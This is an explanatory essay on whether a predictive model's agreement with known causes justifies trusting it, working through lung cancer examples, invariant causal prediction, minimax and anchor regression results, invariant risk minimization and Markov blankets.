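# Does agreement between a predictive model's features and known causes justify trusting it?

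## What it means for a model's features to match known causes

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case, called features, to estimate an unknown one, called the target. Hospitals use such models to estimate who has a disease, and banks use them to estimate who will default on a loan. Analysts usually choose a family of possible rules and have a computer search it for the one that best fits past cases. The search picks up features that correlate with the target, whether or not they help cause it.

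Experts often know some of the causes of the outcome a model predicts. Epidemiologists, for example, know that smoking causes lung cancer. A model that predicts lung cancer from smoking matches that knowledge, while one that predicts it from the make of the hospital's scanner does not, even if both are equally accurate on past patients. Some research supports trusting the smoking model more. *Causality-based Feature Selection* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) argues that causal features make a model easier to interpret and more robust when conditions change. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) goes further and presents selecting causal features as a way to make models ethically and socially responsible. In contrast, the earlier *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) warns that researchers in many disciplines simply assume that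 a model with high explanatory power also has high predictive power.

### A lung cancer model and its causal graph

Suppose a hospital group builds a model to predict whether a person has lung cancer. The model has four features: whether the person smokes, whether they have recently lost weight, whether their fingers have yellow stains, and which make of scanner took their chest image.

A causal graph shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. In this one, arrows run from smoking to lung cancer, from smoking to stained fingers, and from lung cancer to weight loss. No arrow connects the make of the scanner to any other variable. It still predicts cancer because the hospital group took its cancer cases from an oncology centre with make A scanners and its healthy comparison cases from a screening clinic with make B scanners.

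Smoking is a causal feature because it directly causes the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains direct causes through interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. One variable directly causes another if, with all the remaining variables in the graph fixed at some values, intervening on the first changes the second. Stained fingers fail this definition because cleaning a smoker's fingers does not affect the lungs. They are a proxy, a feature that carries information about a cause without being that cause. Weight loss also fails, because helping a patient regain weight does not remove a tumour. It is an effect feature, and *Towards causality-aware predictions in static anticausal machine learning tasks* (2020) uses the standard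 technical name, anti-causal, for prediction tasks in which the target influences the features. The make of the scanner is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the target only because of how someone collected or selected the data.

Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph contains. If smoking does all its harm through tar deposits in the lungs, adding tar to the graph makes tar the direct cause and smoking an indirect one, although the biology has not changed. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), a set of lecture notes, asks why we name smoking as the cause rather than an earlier cause, such as a farmer's decision to grow tobacco, or a later one, such as a mutation in a particular gene. The notes leave it to the practitioner to justify the choice of variables. A list of "known direct causes" therefore always depends on such a choice,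 and a model's features can match one expert's list but not another's.

A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both a feature and the target. The classic proposed example is a genotype that both inclines people to smoke and gives them lung cancer. *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics* (2019) describes a model of this kind by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It also reports the statistician David Freedman's opinion that carefully designed population studies, not statistical analysis of such models, refuted the idea that the genotype was to blame instead of smoking. If the idea had been right, smoking would have been only a proxy for the cause of cancer, as stained fingers are. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that some papers use "confounder" to mean a shortcut.

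Leave the scanner aside and write S for smoking, C for cancer, F for stained fingers and W for weight loss. The graph then splits the joint probability into one factor per variable:

P(S, C, F, W) = P(S) × P(C | S) × P(F | S) × P(W | C)

An environment is a population, place or period from which data come, and a distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift can change any of the factors. If fewer people smoke, P(S) changes. Yu and colleagues give an example in which P(F | S) changes because smokers start hiding the habit and no longer stain their fingers, so a model trained on old records makes errors. A popular slimming drug would change P(W | C). In a town with an asbestos works, P(C | S) itself may differ, and then even the causal feature, smoking, is misleading. The usual argument for causal features assumes that P(C | S)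 stays the same while the other factors change.

A toy model gives a feel for the sizes involved. *LUCAS and LUCAP* describes artificial lung cancer data whose makers invented every probability. Smoking and genetics cause the cancer, coughing is one of its effects, and yellow fingers are a proxy for smoking. Multiplying out the probabilities gives these cancer rates:

| Feature | Role | Cancer rate with / without the feature, as observed | Cancer rate with / without, after an intervention on that feature |
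|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | direct cause | 86% / 33% | 86% / 33% |
| Coughing | effect feature | 89% / 39% | 74% / 74% |
| Yellow fingers | proxy | 83% / 42% | 74% / 74% |

In the observed data, coughing separates the sick from the healthy about as well as smoking does, so predictive accuracy gives little reason to choose one feature over the other. But if we intervened to change whether people cough or smoke, only smoking would still predict who is sick.

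The same graph shows why a good predictor often uses features that are not causes. Yu and colleagues describe the Markov boundary of a target, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Under certain assumptions, it is the smallest set of features that gives the best possible prediction. In LUCAS it contains smoking, genetics, coughing, fatigue and allergy, which is included because it also causes coughing. It excludes yellow fingers, which add nothing to the prediction once smoking is known. Moraffah and colleagues call everything in this set a causal feature, while *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning* (Tople, Sharma and Nori, 2020) reserves the term for direct causes. A model that relies on coughing therefore agrees with causal knowledge under the broad usage but not under the narrow one, which fits the definition of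 a causal feature given above.

### Columns, learned features, and features that a model uses

So far, a feature has been a column in a table. When the model's input is the chest image itself, the features that matter are the patterns the network computes from many pixels at once, because no single pixel causes cancer or results from it in any useful sense.

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) gives an example in which two image features predict a target behaviour but only one causes it. One hidden variable adds a vertical bar to an image, and another adds a horizontal bar. The behaviour becomes more likely when the image contains a horizontal bar, and also when the hidden variable behind the vertical bar is on. The vertical bar therefore predicts the behaviour without causing it, and may well be the stronger correlate. Because the bars appear at random positions, no single pixel corresponds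 to either. The causal feature is a function of the whole image, equal to 1 if a horizontal bar is present and 0 otherwise.

The lung cancer model could therefore still use the make of scanner after the scanner column is deleted. If each make leaves its own grain in the image, the network can compute the make from that grain.

The word "feature" has several meanings when it refers to something inside a network. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) defines a feature as a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the word is used for single neurons, directions in a layer's activation space, entries in a dictionary learned by a second network, and parts of a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) traces some of the confusion to philosophers' distinction between a vehicle, the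 internal component that carries a representation, and its content, the outside condition it stands for. Agreement with known causes concerns content, so a direction in activation space can't be compared with the causes in an epidemiologist's graph until somebody has established what it represents.

Even then, a model may not use a feature that is available to it. If the feature is a column in a table, an analyst can in principle check by changing the entry, holding the rest fixed and seeing whether the output changes. Checking is harder for features inside a network. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a network can extract a representation without letting it influence the output. So even if an analyst can read a patient's smoking history from the internal activations, that alone does not show that the diagnosis depends on it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of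 Inference* (2026) recommends removing or changing the information and observing what happens downstream.

Intervening on a feature can strongly change a model's behaviour even if the feature contributes little when the model runs normally. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) re-examined internal features that appear to mark whether a language model knows a named person or thing. Pushing on those features strongly changed the model's behaviour, as earlier work had found. But when the experimenters swapped in values that occur on natural inputs, each feature alone accounted for only a small fraction of the normal difference in how often the model declined to answer.

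### Three tests of causal agreement

Causal agreement is the match between what a model relies on and the known causal structure. It requires that the model rely on the right variables, that each variable influence the output in the right direction and with the right shape, and that the model rely on nothing else. Audits that stop at a list of important features check only the first requirement.

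A model can include a known cause but get the direction of its effect wrong. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, describe the "birthweight paradox": among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked during pregnancy die less often than those whose mothers did not. A common explanation is that low birth weight is more likely to have a more serious cause when the mother did not smoke. A model that uses both maternal smoking and birth weight will learn this pattern and predict a lower risk for light babies whose mothers smoked. Any expert would list smoking as a cause, but the model's output has the wrong sign if read as the effect of smoking. Its predictions for light babies are still correct, so a causal error is not necessarily a predictive error.

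A model can use the right variables in the right direction and still get the shape of their effect wrong. In LUCAS, the probability of cancer is 23% for people with neither cause, 84% with smoking alone, 87% with the genetic factor alone and 99% with both. A model that simply added the two separate increases would give a person with both causes a probability of 148%. The causal graph would not reveal this mistake because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a graph records which variables depend on which but not the form of the dependence. An expert who knows only the arrows therefore cannot apply this test in full.

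A model can include a known cause among its features while its decisions depend on something else. Suppose the lung cancer model gives 2 points for smoking and 5 for a scanner of make A, and flags anyone with 4 or more. Smoking raises the score, as it should, but it never changes a decision, because the model flags everyone scanned on make A and nobody scanned on make B. Models come to rely on the wrong feature because it is often easier to learn. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) illustrates this with pictures of digits in which the colour of the rightmost patches correlates with the digit, and networks tend to rely on the colour.

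The test of exclusive reliance is strict, though. A model fails it for using weight loss just as it does for using the scanner, even though a good physician would consider weight loss. Tople and colleagues concede in a footnote that predicting a disease from its symptoms may require effect features. They add that using such a model assumes that nobody will ever intervene on the symptoms and that all causes of the symptoms are observed. Whether failing the test should count against a model depends on what the model is for.

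### Three claims about agreement and trust

"Trust this model, because its features match known causes" can mean at least three things. Here A stands for causal agreement and R for adequate reliability, where reliability is the share of a model's outputs that are correct under stated conditions of use.

If A is necessary, no model deserves trust without it. A single model that relies on proxies but has earned trust by other means would refute this claim. If A is sufficient, every model that has it deserves trust. A model that passes all three tests but still errs too often would refute that claim, and such models are not hard to imagine, because the causes may leave much of the outcome undetermined. In LUCAS, a rule that captures the joint effect of smoking and genetics exactly still misclassifies about 16% of people.

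The claim of evidence is weaker, and survives if both of the others fall. It holds that agreement raises the probability of reliability:

P(R | A) > P(R), or equivalently P(A | R) > P(A | not R)

In practice, people usually have test results, T, before they look at a model's features. The useful claim is then that agreement raises the probability of R even when T is known, or P(R | A, T) > P(R | T). This can fail even when P(R | A) > P(R) holds. For example, agreement might be a good sign in an untested model but add nothing once the model has been tested on ten thousand new cases.

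Test results cannot replace judging whether a model's features match known causes either. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) constructs two models, one whose structure matches the phenomenon and one whose structure diverges from it. The two are identical in reliability and in faithfulness, which is how accurately their explanations report what the models do. Neither measure takes the phenomenon's structure as an input, so even together they cannot identify the matching model. Knowledge of the structure has to enter some other way, for instance through curated data, constraints in the model's design, or independent theory.

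### Four things a model may be trusted for

Whether to trust a model also depends on its purpose, which may be to predict in the population its data came from, predict in a new one, guide an intervention, or explain the phenomenon. Jake Hofman, Duncan Watts and co-authors propose a similar division for social science, summarised in the Computational Social Science Lab's *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*. They sort modelling by whether it aims at explanation or prediction and whether it deals with observation or intervention. They find that work combining explanation with prediction under intervention is rare.

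Prediction in the same population requires the least causal knowledge. Hernán and colleagues argue that once experts have chosen the inputs and outputs and measured them in the population of interest, an algorithm can find the mapping between them and calculate its accuracy. The mapping may be opaque, but its accuracy in the studied population "is not in question". The argument therefore depends on what counts as the same population. The scanner model would perform very well on new cases from the oncology centre and the screening clinic. But patients at a general hospital with only one make of scanner are a different population, even if they live in the same city.

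A model's accuracy in one population is not enough to justify trusting it in a new one. Its accuracy there depends on which factors of the joint probability have changed and whether the model relied on them. A model that relies on stained fingers may therefore predict well in one decade and fail in the next.

A model used to guide an intervention must correctly predict what would happen if someone acted. Hernán and colleagues note that a previous hospital stay predicts death among patients with heart failure, yet nobody proposes to reduce deaths by refusing to admit these patients. They hold that no metric computed from observational data can measure the accuracy of a causal estimate, because the estimate depends on assumptions about causal structure that the data do not contain. They make an exception for systems with known rules, such as the board game Go, where an algorithm that has learned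 to play can predict the position after a move that nobody made.

Explaining an effect requires more than measuring it. As Hernán and colleagues point out, a randomised trial can measure the effect of a treatment while the mechanism remains unknown. In principle, a trial could show that giving up smoking prevents lung cancer without anyone knowing about tar.

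## Proofs that predictors built on causes survive changed conditions

No predictor has a smaller worst-case error in new environments than one built on the target's direct causes, provided that the probability of the target given those causes stays the same while other things change, and that a few further assumptions hold. Those further assumptions are hard to satisfy, and the worst case can be far more extreme than the changes that occur in practice.

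### Why the target's relation to its causes stays fixed

A structural equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A causal system has one such equation for each variable, and an intervention replaces only the equation of the variable it sets. Interventions on other variables therefore leave the target's equation unchanged. As long as the target's noise is independent of its direct causes, the distribution of the target given those causes is the same before and after the intervention. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves this for linear systems in a few lines.

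The argument holds only if the predictor uses all the direct causes of the outcome. Suppose that smoking causes lung cancer only through tar, and that cigarette makers add a filter. The filter changes the equation relating smoking to tar, so the probability of cancer given smoking drops, while the probability of cancer given tar stays the same.

The idea comes from economics. Peters and colleagues trace it to Trygve Haavelmo's 1944 work, which calls it autonomy. Equations are autonomous if replacing one leaves all the others unchanged. Judea Pearl and others later used the term "modularity" for much the same property. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) explains the intuition that a causal mechanism is a property of the physical world, so it should not depend on which inputs it receives. When a model instead predicts a cause from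 its effect, the relation between the two usually changes if the inputs shift.

The proof assumes autonomy, which is an assumption about the world. By 2015 it was well known that causal models have this invariance. Peters and colleagues' new step was to use it in reverse, by searching for relations that stay the same across environments and inferring causes from them.

### Invariant causal prediction

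A small system shows how the method works. X causes the target Y, and Y causes Z:

Y = X + noise

Z = cY + noise

All variables have mean 0, and X and the two noise terms are independent, each with variance 1. X could be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of the resulting disease and Z a symptom. Then c is how strongly the disease produces the symptom, and a drug that suppresses the symptom would lower c.

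Suppose analysts don't know this structure but have data on all three variables from two environments. They must assume that nothing has intervened on Y itself, but they don't need to know what differs between the environments. In invariant causal prediction, they test whether Y has the same relation to each subset of the features, including the empty one, in both environments. One version of the test fits a linear regression in one environment and checks whether its predictions hold up in the other. The analysts then keep only the features that appear in every accepted subset.

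With unlimited data, the tests would come out as follows. The first environment always has c = 1 and an X with variance 1.

| Subset | Second environment has c = −1 | Second environment has an X with variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No features | accept: Y has variance 2 in both | reject: Y has variance 2, then 5 |
| X | accept: slope 1 in both | accept: slope 1 in both |
| Z | reject: slope 2/3, then −2/3 | reject: slope 2/3, then 5/6 |
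| X and Z | reject: weights ½ and ½, then ½ and −½ | accept: weights ½ and ½ in both |
| **Intersection** | empty | X |

The method correctly returns X when the variance of X changes. When only c changes, it returns nothing, because Y has the same distribution in both environments and so even the empty subset passes. Peters and colleagues point out that intervening on a variable that the target causes can only rule that variable out as a cause.

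The guarantee is that, for a test with significance level α,

P(every returned feature is a direct cause) ≥ 1 − α

The complete set of direct causes is one of the subsets the analysts test, and a valid test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. When they accept it, the intersection of all accepted subsets contains only direct causes. At α = 0.05, the method therefore returns any false causes at most 5% of the time, whatever the environments are.

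The method protects against false causes but can miss true ones. With data from a single environment, the empty subset trivially passes every comparison, so the method returns nothing. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes it can identify. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear systems with Gaussian noise, it can recover all the direct causes if each feature has an environment in which someone intervened on that feature alone. Under further conditions, a single well-placed intervention is enough. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 features already have more than a million subsets.

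The table also shows that stability does not prove causation. When only the variance of X changes, the subset of X and Z passes the test although Z is an effect. A model that has predicted equally well in several hospitals may therefore still rely on effects of the disease if the hospitals do not differ in how the disease produces its symptoms.

### The minimax theorem

Knowing which features are causes does not settle which features to predict from. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove a result about prediction. Let 𝒫 be the collection of all distributions, apart from some technical restrictions, in which the target has the same distribution given its direct causes as it had in training. Each possible predictor f has a worst-case error over 𝒫, and the theorem identifies the predictor for which this is smallest:

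min over f of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − f(features))²]

Here E_P is the average under the distribution P. The minimax predictor, the one that minimises the maximum, gives the average of Y for the observed values of the direct causes and ignores every other feature. Strictly, the theorem covers any set of features whose relation to the target is invariant, and the direct causes are the main reason to expect such a set to exist.

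In the example, the cause-only predictor estimates Y by X. Its mean squared error is the variance of the noise in Y, which is 1 whatever happens to c or to X. An algorithm that trains on both features with c = 1 arrives at (X + Z)/2, because X and Z each differ from Y by noise of variance 1 and so deserve equal weight. Write N₁ for the noise in Y and N₂ for the noise in Z. The full predictor misses Y by

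Y − (X + Z)/2 = [(1 − c)X + (2 − c)N₁ − N₂]/2

and squaring and averaging gives its error:

[(1 − c)² + (2 − c)² + 1]/4

At c = 1 the full predictor's error is 0.5, half that of the cause-only predictor. Its error rises to 1.5 if the symptom loses all connection with the disease (c = 0), and to 3.5 if the connection reverses (c = −1). The two predictors have equal error at c = (3 ± √5)/2, so the cause-only predictor is more accurate only when c is below about 0.38 or above about 2.62. If a drug halved the strength of the symptom, the full predictor would still be more accurate, with an error of 0.875. Changes in X alone would not increase its error, because at c = 1 the error doesn't depend on X.

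The same algebra shows why the theorem still favours X. A predictor aX + bZ has the error

(1 − a − bc)² + (1 − bc)² + b²

If b is not 0, this grows without limit as c gets larger. If b = 0, it is (1 − a)² + 1, which is smallest at a = 1. Someone who has to prepare for every possible c must therefore ignore Z and predict Y by X.

Few people have to prepare for every possible c. X is still the minimax choice over any smaller range that includes 0, because at c = 0 the symptom carries no information and no predictor can have an error below 1. But if we know that c will stay between 0.2 and 5, X + 0.1Z has an error of at most about 0.97 and beats the cause-only predictor at every value in the range. Using a symptom is therefore the safer policy if we know it will always be at least a weak sign of the disease.

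Two later papers study how the answer depends on which changes are possible. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) considers the case where some mechanisms can change arbitrarily and the rest stay fixed. It shows that a predictor using only part of the stable information can have a lower worst-case error than one using all of it. The earlier theorem does not capture this because it allows any distribution that preserves one conditional relation, including distributions that no change in the permitted mechanisms could produce. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) starts from a list of the variables on which interventions occur, and characterises the largest set of features whose relation to the target stays the same under those interventions. In the example, if interventions affect only X, that set contains both X and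 Z.

A predictor that uses only causes can also have a lower error on average, not only in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a model of the same form as the example, in which c varies at random between environments. If c averages 0, the cause-only predictor has a lower average error than one trained on the pooled data. If c has any other average, this holds only when c varies enough. For the fixed predictor (X + Z)/2 and a c that averages 1 with variance s², the average error is 0.5 + s²/2, so the cause-only predictor is better on average only if s² exceeds 1. With that much variation, the symptom's relation to the disease would vanish or reverse in a fair share of environments.

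### What the theorem requires

The minimax theorem requires every direct cause to be measured. Suppose the disease also depends on diet, W, which nobody has measured, so that Y = X + W + noise. Let W be independent of X, with mean 0 and variance 1. Predicting Y by X then has an error of 2 in training. If the average of W is 3 units higher in a new country, the error there is 11, even though the model's only feature, X, is still a direct cause of the disease.

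The unmeasured variable does more damage if it influences X as well. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give an example with a hidden confounder H and a variable D that records which of two groups a case comes from, coded as 1 or −1:

X = D + H + noise

Y = X + 2H + noise

Raising X by 1 raises Y by 1, so the true causal slope is 1. But ordinary regression of Y on X gives a slope of about 1.67, because H also tends to be high when X is high. The fitted model uses only the right variable and has the right direction of effect, but it still fails the test of causal agreement because its slope is too large.

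Correcting the slope doesn't always improve predictions either, because the true slope protects against interventions on X but not against shifts in the hidden confounder H. If H shifts by an amount t, and X moves only as a result, a model with the true slope has an error of 5 + 4t². Ordinary regression has an error of about 3.2 + 1.8t², which is lower for every t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report the same pattern in a similar system, where a model using the true effect predicts worse than ordinary regression however large the shift in the confounder.

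*Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) identifies a special case in which standard tools reduce the error from confounding. In a regression with several features, the coefficients equal the causal ones plus an error term that depends on how strongly the features correlate with the confounded part of the target. If the hidden sources mix into the features and the target at random, this error behaves like the error from overfitting a small sample, so penalties that shrink coefficients towards zero help against both. Janzing asks readers not to repeat this claim without its strong assumptions, which are hard to check without knowing the confounder.

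The third requirement is that the mechanism behind the target be the same in the new environment. Analysts can test whether it is the same across their training environments, as invariant causal prediction does, but Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that no one can test it for an environment without data. They also doubt that anyone could prove anything useful about such environments without an assumption of this kind. Using the theorem therefore requires a judgement about a place or period that nobody has observed, however good the model's record is.

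Even an unchanged mechanism helps prediction only within the range of causes in the training data. Data on people who smoke up to 20 cigarettes a day don't determine the risk at 60. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves that when interventions push features outside their training range, good prediction is impossible without strong assumptions about the function relating them to the outcome, such as that it continues in a straight line. The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoids this problem only because it assumes the relationship is linear everywhere.

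Tople and colleagues avoid it by assuming that any combination of feature values in the new environment could also have occurred in the old one. Their theorem compares causal models with models that use all available features, but it compares only upper bounds on how much a model's error can rise between training and use. A model with a smaller bound can still have a larger error. In the example, at c = 0.5, the full predictor's error has risen by 0.375 and the cause-only predictor's hasn't risen at all, yet the full predictor is still more accurate. When chance plays a part in the outcome, as it does for most diseases, the ordering of the bounds also holds only for the worst possible new distribution.

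### Anchor regression, a compromise for bounded shifts

Because arbitrary interventions are rare, Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose choosing in advance how large a shift to prepare for. Their method needs an "anchor", a variable such as location, time period or experimental batch that makes the training data differ between groups and that no other variable in the system influences. D is the anchor in the example with the hidden confounder.

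Write r = Y − bX for the residual, the part of the target that a model with slope b leaves unexplained. Write r̄ for the part of r that a linear function of the anchor can predict. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimises

E[(r − r̄)²] + γ E[r̄²]

where γ is a number the analyst sets. If a model is systematically too high in one group and too low in the other, r̄ is large, and a large γ penalises the model heavily for it. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is the same as ordinary regression. At γ = 0 it ignores differences between the groups. As γ grows, it approaches the instrumental variables estimate, which equals the true causal effect if the anchor influences the target only through X and is unrelated to the hidden confounder.

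For linear systems, the quantity above provably equals the largest mean squared error over shifts in the directions in which the anchor moved the variables during training, up to a size that grows with the square root of γ. In the example, the predictor fitted with γ = 5 has the smallest worst-case error over all shifts in X of up to √5, or about 2.24. The groups in the training data were each shifted by 1, so this range extends to shifts a little more than twice as large as those in training.

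The equations give these errors:

| Setting | Slope | No shift in X | Shift of 1.8 | Shift of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 2 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 19.0 |
| γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10.3 |
| γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| γ → ∞ (true causal effect) | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Predicting with the true effect gives the most stable error, but also the largest error when nothing shifts. This approach does better than ordinary regression only at shifts above 2, and better than the compromise only above about 3.5. For moderate shifts, the compromise predicts best. Its slope of 1.29 deliberately departs from the true effect to improve prediction, though an expert who knew that effect would mark the slope as wrong.

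Anchor regression's bound on prediction error holds even when the anchor directly influences the target or the hidden confounder, which prevents the analyst from recovering the true causal effect. The bound does not cover shifts in directions that the anchor never produced in training. Choosing γ also requires a judgment about how much conditions will change, which training data cannot supply.

### Invariant risk minimization

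All of these methods start from a list of measured features, which an image does not come with. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization in 2019 for such cases. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, state its objective as follows. Let Φ be the part of a network that turns an input into features, w the classifier on top of it, and R_e the average loss in training environment e:

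minimise the average of R_e(Φ, w) over all training environments,

on condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them

In the system of X, Y and Z, a Φ that passes on only X meets the condition, because the best slope is 1 in every environment. A Φ that passes on both X and Z fails it if c differs between the training environments, because the best weights then differ too. Researchers hoped that networks trained this way would discard unstable features and keep the causes. Since the exact condition is hard to enforce, practical versions penalize violations of it in the loss.

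Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this hope mathematically. In their model, each input mixes invariant features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. They assume unlimited data from each environment, so none of the failures comes from small samples.

If the mixing is linear, success depends on whether the number of training environments, E, is greater than the number of dimensions in which environmental features vary, d. If it is, then apart from degenerate cases, every useful solution that meets the condition relies only on invariant features and works in all environments. If E is at most d, some solution relies on environmental features and has a lower loss than the ideal predictor, so the method selects it. This happens because, with so few environments, some combination of the environmental features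 happens to have the same best weight in all of them, and so meets the condition just as a cause would. A solution that uses only environmental features can even have a lower loss than the ideal predictor in training environments where those features are informative enough. If scans from different hospitals vary in 50 independent ways that correlate with the diagnosis, the method needs data from at least 51 hospitals.

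Adding more environments does not generally solve the problem when the mixing is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the ideal one near the training data and like an ordinary network everywhere else. Its penalty is exponentially small in d, and telling it apart from the ideal predictor would take exponentially many samples. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it relies on environmental features for nearly every input. If their correlation with the label has reversed, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training will necessarily find it. Still, the method offers no guarantee in the situations it was designed for.

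Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of invariant risk minimization can miss the natural invariance, even in very simple cases that follow the method's own motivating examples. It can also do worse in new environments than ordinary training. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, consider methods for coping with new environments more broadly. They prove that several sets of conditions would each be sufficient for success, but argue that nobody can verify any of them with only a few training environments.

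Even if a network found only invariant features, those features might not be causes. Rosenfeld and colleagues write their model with the label causing the invariant features, and note that the same distribution could equally arise if the features caused the label. An effect is as invariant as a cause if the mechanism producing it never changes. A network could therefore pass every test of stability while relying on effects of the label.

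### What agreement is sufficient for

Even with these proofs, agreement with known causes does not by itself justify trusting a model. The model with the unmeasured dietary cause used a true cause with the correct slope and still failed abroad. If the other assumptions also hold and the noise is independent of the causes, as in the linear examples, agreement guarantees only that the model's mean squared error will be the same in a new environment as in the old one.

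An error that stays the same across environments can still be large. In the example, X leaves half of the variance of Y unexplained, and if the noise were ten times larger, the error would be 10 in every environment. Agreement with known causes gives a reason to expect that accuracy measured in one place will carry over to another, but someone still has to measure that accuracy and decide whether it is good enough. Accuracy carries over less reliably for yes-or-no targets. In the artificial lung cancer data, the error rate of the rule based on smoking and genetics would rise from about 16% to 23% in a population without smokers or carriers of the genetic factor, even though no mechanism had changed.

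The case for predicting from causes alone is strongest in a new population where the relations between the target and its effects may change drastically or in unknown ways. The proofs also support using causes alone to predict the target after someone intervenes on a feature. If doctors suppress the symptom Z by 2 units without treating the disease, the full predictor's estimate of severity falls by 1, while the cause-only predictor's estimate correctly stays the same. For milder changes, the proofs give no general reason to prefer causes, and Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, found no advantage for them on any of 16 real prediction tasks. In the example, restricting the model to causes doubles its error in the original population, from 0.5 to 1.

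## Proofs about whether good prediction needs causal features

Restricting a model to causes usually makes it less accurate in an unchanged population, because the best predictor there generally also uses features that are not causes. A perfect predictor may use no causes at all. A 2024 theorem shows that an agent that adapts well to a wide enough range of changes must have learned the causal structure behind them. These results are compatible because an agent that knows the causal structure can still use features that are not causes to make predictions.

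### The Markov blanket

Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Augmented Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Feature Selection*, use "Markov blanket" for what Yu and colleagues call the Markov boundary. Once we know the target's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects, the target is statistically independent of all other features.

The reason is that a causal graph splits the joint probability into one factor per variable. When we compute the probability of the target Y given everything else, any factor that doesn't mention Y is the same for every value of Y and cancels. What remains is

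P(Y | all other variables) ∝ P(Y | causes of Y) × ∏ P(E | Y, other causes of E)

where the product runs over the direct effects E of Y, and ∝ means equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. No variable outside the blanket appears on the right-hand side.

A predictor that uses only causes keeps the first factor and drops the product. With unlimited data from an unchanged population, it can't be more accurate than the best predictor that uses the whole blanket, because that predictor could give the effects no weight if they didn't help.

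The other causes of the effects are the least intuitive members of the blanket. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, 20% have an allergy, the two are independent, and patients cough exactly when they have at least one of them. Learning about the allergy alone leaves the probability of disease at 10%. Knowing only that a patient coughs raises it to about 36%. Among patients who cough, the probability is 100% for those without the allergy and 10% for those with it. The model therefore needs the allergy as a feature, although the allergy neither causes the disease nor results from it.

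Yang and colleagues point out that if the target cannot cause any of the features, its Markov blanket contains only causes. Their example is using readings taken during a period to predict whether a hard disk will have failed by the end of it. The case for using causes as features is therefore stronger in forecasting than in diagnosis. However, if a common cause is missing from the data, the blanket may also include a proxy for it.

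### Predicting causes from their effects

Many standard prediction tasks involve predicting a cause from its effects. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of recognising handwritten digits. A person's intention to write a 7 causes the movements that produce the image, so the label causes the features. Similarly, in diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms used to identify it.

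The paper, which by its own account proves no theorems, makes an assumption close to autonomy, namely that the mechanism P(X | Y) by which a cause Y produces its effect X is independent of how common Y is. If the assumption holds, a change in how common a disease is doesn't change P(symptom | disease), but it does change P(disease | symptom), which is what a diagnostic model estimates.

Suppose 90% of people with a disease have a symptom, and 10% of people without the disease have it too. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, 90% of those with the symptom have the disease. In a clinic where only 10% are ill, the figure is 50%. A model trained in the first clinic overestimates the risk in the second, although the biology is the same. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

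new odds given the symptom = old odds given the symptom × (new odds of disease / old odds of disease)

Here the old odds of disease given the symptom are 9 to 1, and the overall odds of disease have fallen from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds given the symptom are even.

The second clinic may not need diagnosed cases to make this correction. If a share p of its patients are ill, the share with the symptom is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. If 26% have the symptom, p must be 20%. In general, no two distributions of the cause can produce the same distribution of the effect, a condition Schölkopf and colleagues describe. The clinic must also know that the prevalence has changed and the mechanism hasn't. A drug that suppresses the symptom would also lower the share of patients who have it, and the clinic could not tell from these data whether the drug or a lower prevalence was responsible.

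Measuring the causes as well can make the correction unnecessary. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers environments that differ only in the distribution of the causes:

P(causes, Y, effects | environment) = P(causes | environment) × P(Y | causes) × P(effects | Y)

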